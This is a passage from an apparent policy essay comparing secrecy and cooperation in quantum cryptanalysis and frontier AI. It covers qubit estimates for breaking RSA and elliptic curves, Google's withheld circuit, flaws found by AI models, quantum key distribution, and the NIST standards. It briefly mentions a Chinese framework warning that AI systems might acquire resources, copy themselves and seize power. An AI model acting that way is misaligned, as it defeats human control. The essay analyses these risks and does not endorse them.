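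In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Much of the reduction came from an arithmetic method that French researchers, including André Schrottenloher, had introduced a year earlier. The method represents a large number by its remainders after division by small primes. For example, 100 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other number from 0 to 104 leaves the same remainders. A quantum computer can work on one small remainder at a time and reuse the qubits, so it doesn't have to hold several 2,048-bit numbers at once. Gidney's design needed about 1,400 logical qubits, down from about 6,200. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly.

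The smaller machine would have to run for much longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. The second figure is an upper limit, but it shows that Gidney reduced the machine's size mostly by having it run longer. A spy service would accept the longer run, since a stolen diplomatic message is still worth reading a week later.

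The estimates of early 2026 relied more on better error correction. In the usual method, the surface code, qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their four nearest neighbors. This is relatively easy to build but uses hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one. Newer codes need fewer but require links between distant qubits. Aaronson explains in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the Caltech team behind the 10,000-qubit estimate used such codes, which suit neutral atoms because the machine can move the atoms.

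A group in Sydney used related codes to lower the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to below 100,000. Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* describes the work as serious and plausible but warns that the codes are harder to engineer, especially with superconducting qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) adds that every qubit would need links to ten others and that nobody has an efficient way to decode the errors. Part of the drop in the estimate therefore comes from assuming a machine that is harder to build.

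The paper by Babbush and colleagues gives the Google estimate for elliptic-curve encryption. Elliptic-curve keys are typically 256 bits long, against 2,048 for RSA, because they are harder to break with ordinary computers than RSA keys of the same length. The difficulty of breaking a key with Shor's algorithm depends mostly on its length, so quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve encryption before RSA.

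The difficulty of the attack depends on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it is by far the slowest common operation on error-corrected qubits. One earlier design needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many logical qubits. Google found a circuit with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates.

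The gate count also gives the running time. Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for each Toffoli gate and add 50% for other work, so 70 million gates take 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Half the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key. A machine could do that half in advance and finish in about nine minutes once it had the key, slightly less time than Bitcoin usually takes to record a payment.

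| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Links per qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 4 |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 4 |
| Sydney group, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | 10 |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 4 |

Researchers made all these savings on paper or with ordinary computers. A government could do the same in secret without buying a single refrigerator.

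### Google withholds a circuit

In late 2025, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing these estimates to avoid helping adversaries, and that they might already have stopped. He compared these researchers to the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result only through military channels. A year earlier, Frisch and Lise Meitner had published their explanation of nuclear fission in *Nature*.

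A reader of his blog objected that anyone able to build a code-breaking quantum computer could surely work out how to use it. That is a good point about governments, though a better circuit would still let them break codes with a smaller machine. It is a weaker point about criminals, who might rent a quantum computer over the internet and run a published circuit.

Aaronson soon moved toward openness. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had argued about openness for decades and had settled on publishing, usually after a delay that gives people time to fix the problem. The delay is often 90 days.

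Google chose a compromise between publishing the improvement and keeping it secret. Gidney had found it about a year before he described the episode in June 2026. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he wanted to publish it as usual, but some people resisted because they feared it would help attackers more than defenders. He puts the chance that a code-breaking machine will exist within years at between 10% and 50%. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government.

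Google published the size of its circuits along with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof works like this:

1. Google published a short digital fingerprint of the secret circuit, which commits it to that circuit.
2. A program used the circuit's own data to generate 9,000 random test problems, so Google could not pick easy ones.
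3. The program ran the circuit on the problems and checked its answers.
4. Other software produced a proof that the program had run correctly. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the circuit.

The proof covers point addition, the step that takes up most of the attack's computation. It doesn't cover the estimate of half a million physical qubits, which depends on hardware assumptions that Google explained openly.

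The secret didn't last. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security company found bugs in the proof software and used them to forge a proof that it had a better circuit, which it did not have. Google fixed the bugs, and its own result still stood. In a forum thread, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Marcel Tiepelt called the numbers "not so surprising" and guessed that Google had used known shortcuts.

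Two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher published comparable circuits in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney congratulated him and explained that Schrottenloher had realized he could use a better way to multiply numbers, which Google had already published in a paper about a different algorithm.

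Public research then overtook Google. An open challenge, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), produced a point-addition circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million gates for Schrottenloher's smallest, although the two counts follow somewhat different conventions. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs for the whole attack that need 24.9 to 28.2 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. The 1,380-qubit design uses fewer logical qubits than Google's 1,450-qubit circuit and less than half as many gates.

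Gidney now thinks Google should simply publish, because announcing a secret result attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A hostile government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten. His reasoning is convincing for a small field in which everyone uses the same methods. But it doesn't apply to an unannounced secret, and an intelligence agency with a better circuit would have no reason to announce it.

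Google's decision fits poorly with the interpretation of quantum programs as a race. The company became more secretive while the machine was still hypothetical, so it was acting on a forecast. But leading experts made that forecast about their own work, so it is a better reason for caution than the Chinese code-breaking scares.

### Guards instead of classification

The US government has so far put more effort into guarding quantum research than into classifying it. An FBI counterintelligence team for the field shares information about spies and hackers with companies and universities. The team can help a company protect its trade secrets, but it can't stop a professor from publishing. The White House order of June 2026 seeks to enlarge the team and calls for security controls that don't hold back innovation too much.

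DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is more closed. Companies show the details of their designs to government experts, who judge whether those designs could lead to a useful machine by 2033. DARPA announces which companies advance but publishes little of the technical evidence. The White House order directs agencies to share supply-chain information from the program with one another as fully as possible, and doesn't mention any classified work in the program. Most of the confidentiality probably protects the companies from competitors, but it also means the government may know much better than the public how close the companies are to building a useful machine.

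The same order requires annual reports to the president on what larger commercial quantum computers mean for national security, including for encryption, but it does not require that the reports be published. By contrast, the Energy Department is supposed to release a summary of the specifications for its planned scientific computer.

### What China hides

China hides its plans and budgets more than its scientific results. According to *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*, the national laboratory in Hefei marked its 2025 project guidelines as not to be publicly reproduced. Such guidelines list the problems the state will fund scientists to solve, so they would show a rival where China thinks it is weak. The government has also never disclosed the budget of its quantum "mega project", and no Western estimate of Chinese spending includes military research.

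The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission complains that China's reported breakthroughs often lack independent verification, which makes it hard to tell scientific progress from political display. The complaint is fair, but very few laboratories could build a 105-qubit processor to check a rival's result. Letting outsiders test existing machines is more practical, and several American companies do. Chinese scientists do publish their most important work, including USTC's 105-qubit chip and error-correction experiment, in enough detail for others to compare the results with Google's.

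Military usefulness doesn't explain this pattern very well. Sensing is the branch of quantum technology closest to wide military use, and Pan Jianwei told local officials that the Hefei laboratory's work on quantum measurement would be immediately useful to the armed forces. Yet researchers at a Chinese military university have published openly on quantum navigation, which would be among the first subjects to disappear from journals if secrecy depended only on usefulness.

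China may be more open in AI than in quantum research for commercial reasons. Alibaba gains users and influence by giving away a model, as it did in Singapore, but the Hefei laboratory would gain nothing by publishing its research priorities.

### What silence can prove

The U.S.-China Commission assumes that China is hiding its most advanced code-breaking work. China's silence adds very little support for this assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret program far ahead of its published work. The chance of hearing nothing about such a program is 95% if it exists and, because false rumors sometimes circulate, 90% if it doesn't. After hearing nothing, the analyst should raise the estimate to only about 10.5%.

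If scientists who used to publish suddenly stopped, that would be stronger evidence of secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. The equivalent today would be the disappearance of papers on quantum attacks or error correction. New estimates for quantum attacks were still appearing in November 2026. The evidence from Hefei is a little older, from December 2025, when the USTC team reported its logical qubit.

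The lack of impressive demonstrations is much less informative. Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, argues that error correction requires a great deal of hardware before a machine can factor even a small number reliably, but comparatively little more to factor a large one. This is his reply to skeptics, who often point out that quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers. In his view, a quantum computer that could factor a 32-bit number would already be uncomfortably close to breaking real keys. The public record could therefore look unimpressive until shortly before a machine can break them.

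A secret machine would leave other traces. It would need refrigerators or lasers, control electronics and a large team from a very small profession. Some of those specialists would stop publishing or disappear from public view. Improving the attack algorithm takes only a few people and some computers, so foreign analysts are more likely to miss a secret improvement than a finished machine.

### Withheld models

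AI companies began keeping secrets before armies had much use for their models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months because it feared misuse. Two graduate students released their own copy during that time. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its size or training, citing both competition and safety.

By 2026 companies were also restricting who could use some finished models. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected organizations. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, don't expect such restrictions to work for long. CyberScoop reports that they expect the leading models' hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year.

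The US government has arranged to see some models before the public does. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test their models early, and a presidential order in June 2026 created a voluntary system of government access before release. As in DARPA's benchmarking, companies show officials work that competitors can't see. Companies may be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests, because the export order on Anthropic's models that same month showed what officials could do after a release they considered unsafe.

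Every developer also has models it has not released, if only because testing takes time. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is still working on a model or has decided not to release it. In late 2026, some unreleased models began to find weaknesses in encryption.

### One discovery published, another withheld

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the lattice mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack, and that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before releasing it publicly.

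Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did list several encryption methods that operators should find and remove from the most sensitive government networks, but it does not approve any of them for use there and did not claim that anyone had broken them.

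On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the agencies' warning concerned a separate discovery. Many readers had thought it was about the lattice attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

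On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

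Anthropic published an attack with no practical use and withheld one on systems that people rely on. This is the clearest case in either field of secrecy increasing with usefulness, as the race reading predicts. But ordinary security practice would lead to the same choice, because researchers who find a serious flaw usually keep the details private until others can fix it. Outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is right. If the companies publish their methods once most systems have switched to new encryption, they will have followed ordinary practice, though with an unusually long delay. The NSA may prefer that they never publish, since part of its job is to read foreign communications and some foreign systems will still have the weakness.

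Outsiders also know much less about these discoveries than they did about Google's circuits. Google disclosed exactly which encryption it could attack and what resources the attack would take, and it gave everyone a way to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the public no proof, so people have to trust the companies and a few officials. A bank can't tell whether the weaknesses make an attack on its systems slightly easier or possible for the first time.

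### Secrecy by law and by choice

Nuclear weapons are the main American example of secrecy that the law imposes on everyone. Information about their design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory with no government funding. No comparable US law covers quantum circuits or AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withhold their discoveries, though all three consulted officials first. British officials who learned of the new weaknesses through classified channels probably face stricter legal limits on disclosure than the companies that found them.

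IBM made a similar choice in the 1970s. While designing an encryption standard, its engineers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990.

The secret lasted about 15 years because few people outside governments studied ciphers at the time. The new weaknesses are likely to become public much sooner. Two companies found them separately within a few months, with models that others will probably match before long. According to Constantin, the companies acknowledged in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Congress could require American companies to keep such discoveries secret, but the law would not apply to DeepSeek.

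## Do rivals cooperate on defenses?

A government can't stop its rivals from finding weaknesses in encryption, but it can replace the encryption they might break. Rivals have some reason to cooperate on the replacement, because new encryption protects whoever installs it, whether or not others install it too. China and the United States nevertheless started with very different approaches to the quantum threat. China built a physical network for sending encryption keys, while the United States ran a public contest for new encryption algorithms.

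### How a key crosses China

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale quantum key distribution*, calculate that 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber would deliver about 0.3 photons a century, even from a perfect source sending ten billion a second. China therefore divides long routes into short links joined by relay stations. Suppose Beijing wants to share a key with Shanghai through a single relay in Jinan:

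1. Beijing and the relay use quantum key distribution to agree on a key, say 1011.
2. The relay and Shanghai do the same on their own link and get a different key, 0110.
3. The relay compares the two keys digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. It announces the result, 1101, in public.
4. Shanghai flips the digits of its own key wherever the announcement has a 1. This turns 0110 into 1011, which is Beijing's key.

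An eavesdropper who hears the announcement learns only where the keys differ, which is useless without one of the keys. But the relay knows both keys, so a spy who bribes a technician there can copy them without disturbing any photons.

Longer routes repeat the process at every relay. *Quantum repeaters* (2022) warns that a key on the Beijing–Shanghai line may be insecure if anyone compromises any of its 32 relays. If each relay had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one being compromised that year would be more than a quarter. The Micius satellite loses far less light than fiber, but it is also a relay, so its Chinese operators could in principle have read the keys for the 2017 video call between Vienna and Beijing.

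China's newer network is more than 10,000 kilometers long and works on the same principle. In *Implementation of carrier-grade quantum communication networks over 10000 km*, Chen, Li and colleagues count 145 main stations about 70 kilometers apart, of which 104 only pass keys along. The local networks in 20 cities can support just over 800 user sites. In a ten-week trial between Harbin and Shenzhen, the slowest link, which limits the whole route, produced 9.75 kilobits of key a second.

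That rate matters because perfect secrecy requires a one-time pad, which uses up one digit of key for every digit of message. A one-megabyte photograph would need about 14 minutes' worth of key. Users can instead use the quantum keys for ordinary symmetric encryption, which needs only 256 digits at a time, but then the message's safety depends on mathematics again.

Chen and colleagues, who work for Chinese quantum network companies, acknowledge that quantum physics doesn't protect the layers above the light signals. They describe strict physical access controls at the relays. Snowden's disclosures had made Beijing worry about foreign spies, so it may accept relays that are on Chinese soil under Chinese guard, but a foreign bank would have more reason to hesitate.

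### Why Western agencies declined

In October 2020, the NSA (2020) published advice on quantum key distribution that it had previously kept inside the government. The agency does not recommend the technology for national security systems unless several problems are solved. According to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, the equipment is expensive and hard to patch, relays add the risk of a dishonest insider, and real devices are less secure than the theory predicts. An attacker can also exploit the system's eavesdropper detection by disturbing the line, which forces the two sides to throw away their keys.

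The NSA also objects that quantum key distribution can't verify who is at the other end. Users need either a secret they already share or a digital signature, and a signature that resists quantum computers comes from post-quantum cryptography. If they trust that mathematics to identify each other, they could use similar mathematics to agree on a key and skip the special hardware. The objection is incomplete, because the signature only has to stay secure during the exchange, and someone who broke it ten years later could not recover the quantum key.

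An agency that reads other countries' messages might have its own reasons to discourage them from using a secure technology. But the French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies made much the same case in their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, which the French agency, ANSSI (2024), released in January. They saw practical uses only in a few niches and gave priority to post-quantum cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further in August 2025, when its *Quantum networking technologies* ruled out support for government or military use. All these agencies published their reasoning, so outsiders can judge it without trusting them.

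Good encryption makes an intercepted message useless only until someone breaks the encryption, and the main quantum threat is to messages that spies have stored for later. *Keeping classified information secret in a world of quantum computing* (Tibbetts, 2020) therefore goes too far in arguing that detecting an eavesdropper adds little when messages are well encrypted.

The technology's supporters want to use both defenses. The Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), which draws on universities and companies working on quantum communication, calls the choice between them a "false dichotomy". Many potential customers are unconvinced. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), a study for the British government based on 38 interviews, found only research projects, tests and pilots. None of the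 interviewees were in China, however, so the study missed the largest network in the world.

### America stops and Europe follows

American officials were familiar with quantum key distribution when they turned it down. Zhang and colleagues credit DARPA with supporting the first network for it, built in Boston in 2003. China later built a far larger network and launched the Micius satellite. This gave American advocates an argument for more quantum funding, but the United States did not copy either project.

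The European Union started its own quantum communication network. Seven member states signed a declaration in 2019, less than two years after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, and all 27 have now joined. The European Commission's *European Quantum Communication Infrastructure* says the network will protect governments, hospitals and power grids. The Commission also wants the critical components to use European technology and expects the project to contribute to "European digital sovereignty".

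Progress has been slow. *DemoQuanDT* (Horoschenkoff, Henrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a 923-kilometer demonstration link between Berlin and Bonn. The first satellite, Eagle-1, was due to launch in late 2024. In January 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) expected it to launch in 2026. *Eagle-1 Slips to 2028* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the head of the company leading the project has since moved the date to late 2027 or early 2028, at least 11 years after Micius.

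France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are thus helping to build a network for a technology that their own security agencies advise against using for most purposes. Britain has a similar split between its security agency and its ministers, who want the world's most advanced quantum network by 2035. One possible reason, according to Technopolis, is that today's systems give companies and researchers experience they will need for later networks that connect quantum computers and sensors.

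States evidently don't copy every rival project. The United States declined to copy this one because it thought it had a cheaper and better defense. Europe had access to the same defense but went ahead with the project, partly to build an industry it could control, as the independence reading would predict. Fear of falling behind China may also have contributed, but Europe has moved too slowly for this to look like a race.

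### An open contest for new encryption

In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited cryptographers worldwide to submit replacements for the public-key systems that a quantum computer could break. It received 82 proposals from 25 countries and published the 69 that met its requirements. Teams spent years attacking one another's designs.

Openness was useful partly because NIST had a reputation to repair. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had pointed to an NSA back door in a random number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST withdrew the generator the next year, but foreign governments were unlikely to accept another secretive process.

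The public attacks exposed serious flaws. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a Belgian cryptographer at IBM in Zurich, showed how to break a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, over a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Leuven broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Experts had studied both designs for years without finding these flaws, so a small government team working in secret could easily have missed them.

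NIST finished three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which are for digital signatures. Most of ML-KEM's designers worked at European universities and companies, so it is largely a European invention, even though people call it the American standard.

Chinese cryptographers also took part in NIST's contest. LAC, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among the 26 designs that reached the second round, but NIST dropped it in 2020. By then LAC had won one of the top prizes in China's own contest. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms. South Korea, an American ally, had chosen the winners of its own contest a month earlier.

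China could use the results of the US contest for free, but its experts can examine every line of ML-KEM and still not know whether the NSA has an unpublished attack, as it did with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Running a separate contest gives China some control over that risk, though equipment sold in both markets may have to support two sets of algorithms.

Governments also compete over whose standards other countries adopt. Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, says China presses Southeast Asian countries to adopt its quantum standards if they want money from its Belt and Road infrastructure program. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US president's June 2026 order on encryption also tells diplomats and the Department of War to encourage foreign governments and industries to adopt the US encryption standards set by NIST.

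The same order, number 14412, also sets domestic deadlines. According to Ivezic's *Trump Signs PQC Executive Order with Hard 2030 and 2031 Deadlines* (2026), federal systems must move to the NIST standards by deadlines in those two years. Pillsbury adds that contractors covered by the rules must comply by December 31, 2030. Some of those contractors are likely to be foreign, so the purchasing rule could spread the American standards abroad without a treaty.

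The order's timetable is ambitious. Tibbetts quotes an NSA statement that new algorithms often take 20 years to reach every national security system. At that pace, a standard published in 2024 would be fully adopted in 2044. The order gives federal agencies about a third of that time, and GAO has found their preparations incomplete.

### A new attack on lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattices, the many-dimensional grids that also appeared in the factoring scare of 2022. The underlying problem can be viewed as solving equations that contain errors. A student can find *x* and *y* from two exact equations, such as 3*x* + 5*y* = 19 and 2*x* + *y* = 8. With hundreds of unknowns and a small random error added to each answer, finding the hidden values becomes extremely hard.

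A fully random set of such equations takes up a lot of space. The NIST designs save space by building much of the set from repeated patterns. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and they have long worried that an attacker could exploit the repetition.

The attack that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 uses a quantum algorithm. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes its running time as "quasi-polynomial", which means that the attacker's work grows much more slowly than before as the problem gets larger. On smaller problems, the new attack can still take much more work than the older one. The table illustrates this with invented formulas that have the right general shape. The older attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps, and the new one takes 2^((log₂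 *n*)³).

| Size of the problem, *n* | Steps for the older attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

In this example, the new attack outperforms the other only in the last row, where both are completely impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reached a similar conclusion about the real standards. The new attack would also need a large quantum computer. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that lattice cryptography is not broken.

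The standards therefore remain in place, though there is less reason to be confident in them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve soon and doesn't know whether it will ever threaten keys of practical size. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are safer but less efficient.

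The group, a new panel of 21 experts, advised organizations to keep replacing their old encryption, because a quantum computer could break it far more easily than its replacements. It also recommended combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and asked NIST to standardize a wider range of designs. NIST had already started. SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices, and in March 2025 the agency chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for the lattice-based ML-KEM.

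The leading winners of China's separate contest in 2020 also used structured lattices, so a different national standard based on the same mathematics wouldn't add much insurance.

Once Anthropic's papers were public, Chinese cryptographers could read the warning and check their own systems just as Americans could, without the two countries having to trust each other or sign anything. Commercial rivals cooperated too. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum encryption.

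### An atomic agency for quantum and AI

Kop proposes a treaty modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. His version would limit the spread of especially dangerous quantum capabilities, leave room for later limits on certain weapons, and guarantee the right to peaceful research.

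A new body would enforce the treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials. States would declare their sensitive work, and the new body's inspectors would check the declarations remotely and, where governments agreed, in person. Countries that complied would get help with harmless uses. Kop thinks such a system could prevent an arms race and make it safer for scientists to work together.

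He acknowledges that inspectors would need access to laboratories and data centers full of state and commercial secrets, and that governments would have to agree on what counts as a weapon. These problems look even harder when compared with nuclear inspection. The IAEA can weigh enriched uranium, and it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. A quantum computer's hardware would look the same to an inspector whether it was used to model a battery or break an encryption key.

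A limit on size would also go out of date quickly. If governments had agreed in 2019 to allow machines of up to a million qubits, the published estimates would have given them a 20-fold safety margin, but better algorithms would have removed it by 2025. Such a treaty would need regular revision, perhaps by experts who knew of improvements they weren't free to share.

Large quantum computers are hard to hide completely, so inspectors might at least confirm how many exist. But the states that mattered most would have little reason to admit inspectors. A government close to building a code-breaking machine would want to use it for spying, which no general treaty forbids in peacetime, and one that had already replaced its encryption would have less to fear from another state's machine.

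Kop's more modest suggestions have better prospects. He would start with existing organizations, a nonbinding United Nations declaration and common technical standards, and let the United States and China resume joint work in areas that aren't sensitive. The UN General Assembly did something similar for AI in March 2024, when it adopted a nonbinding resolution on safe AI, drafted by the United States and cosponsored by China, that created no inspectors.

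### Does AI have a shared defense?

The closest AI equivalent to new encryption is repaired software. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the fix is safer, whatever their rivals do. But this helps only against hacking, and developers have to keep fixing the new flaws that models find every few months.

Governments have a stronger reason to share methods for keeping AI systems under human control than to share post-quantum encryption. Encryption protects a country's own messages even if its neighbors do nothing, but a country that controls its own AI perfectly could still suffer if a rival lost control of a powerful system. While the NSA may prefer that foreign targets keep weak encryption, neither the United States nor China would gain from an uncontrollable AI in the other's data centers.

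Sharing is still awkward because safety and usefulness are hard to separate. The human feedback that taught early chatbots to refuse harmful requests also taught them to follow instructions, which helped make them successful products. Detailed test results can show a rival what a model can do. No AI control method is as well defined as ML-KEM, which any expert can test for weaknesses and any company can install.

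Governments have started the kind of joint testing that has to come before any standard. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and a year later ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, formed an international network. Members have run the same tests on the same models, including tests of AI agents, and learned that small differences in method can change the results.

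China was not among the founding members. Its counterpart, a group of universities and research institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. Meanwhile, the American institute was moving toward competition. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its report on DeepSeek a few months later emphasized how far the Chinese models trailed American ones in performance and security.

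Direct talks between the United States and China have so far been most specific about nuclear weapons. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment has no means of verification, but each side would want to follow it even if the other cheated, much as each would want secure encryption whatever the other did.

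Chinese officials have also warned publicly about losing control of AI. A government-backed safety framework in September 2024 raised the possibility that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take power from people. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. Such statements are easy to make and support Beijing's claim to a larger role in setting international rules. But they describe the same danger that many Western researchers do, which would give the two countries' experts something specific to discuss.

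The dispute over who sets the rules has spread from encryption to AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

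## How far does the quantum record carry over to frontier AI?

American and Chinese officials argue about AI rules in much the same words they use about encryption standards. But similar arguments can have different causes, and quantum technology and frontier AI differ in who pays for them, what they can already do, how outsiders can test them, which supplies a government can block, how long a lead lasts and whether they endanger their own developers. Some of these differences weaken the quantum lessons for AI, while others strengthen or reverse them.

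### Money and customers

Governments paid for much of the early work on quantum technology, but companies pay for nearly all frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, 14 times the government's total for those twelve years.

This contrast is shrinking because private investment in quantum companies has surged. McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* puts private investment in quantum start-ups at about $12.3 billion in 2025, up from $1–2 billion annually earlier in the decade. Governments and other institutions invested about $0.3 billion. TechCentral.ie reports that the public share fell from about a third in 2024 to 3% in 2025. These figures exclude grants to university and government laboratories, through which states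 still fund a good deal of quantum science. But most of the policy record dates from before the surge, when start-ups depended more on public money.

The budget lessons from quantum therefore apply only weakly to AI. When Congress let the National Quantum Initiative Act expire, quantum researchers became less sure of their funding, but a similar lapse in an AI research law would hardly slow OpenAI or Google. The first place to look for action and reaction in AI spending is the companies' data-center plans, not government budgets. The lesson about technology hype applies more strongly, because an exaggerated claim can now attract far more money.

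China is a partial exception. The Next Web (2026) puts China's 2025 private AI investment at $12.4 billion, one twenty-third of the American figure, but this probably understates total Chinese investment because the state supports AI in other ways. China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in 2025, about twice as many as North America, according to Stanford HAI, though the count doesn't show how powerful they are.

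The two technologies are even further apart in sales. Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing's Quarter*, puts the combined third-quarter revenue of IonQ, Quantinuum, D-Wave and Rigetti at $188.8 million, of which $83.5 million came from a chip factory IonQ had bought. Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, about 570 times that total and about 1,000 times the total without the factory.

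Quantum revenue is growing fast from this low base. Quantinuum (2026) reported that its quarterly revenue had more than tripled in a year, but only to $9.1 million. IonQ announced a profit of $564 million, but this came from a change in the accounting value of its warrants (rights to buy its shares). Its ordinary business lost money.

McKinsey estimates that quantum computing companies earned just over $1 billion in 2025, but that the technology could be worth $1.3–2.7 trillion to the world economy by 2035. PostQuantum's *McKinsey Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) warns that the numbers "deserve scrutiny". AI forecasts can be just as inflated, but people who use AI at work every day have some experience to check them against.

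Governments can restrict quantum computers early with little harm because few people want to buy them. That lesson doesn't carry over to AI, where a ban can interrupt work that customers already depend on and cut the revenue that pays for the next model.

### How long does a lead last?

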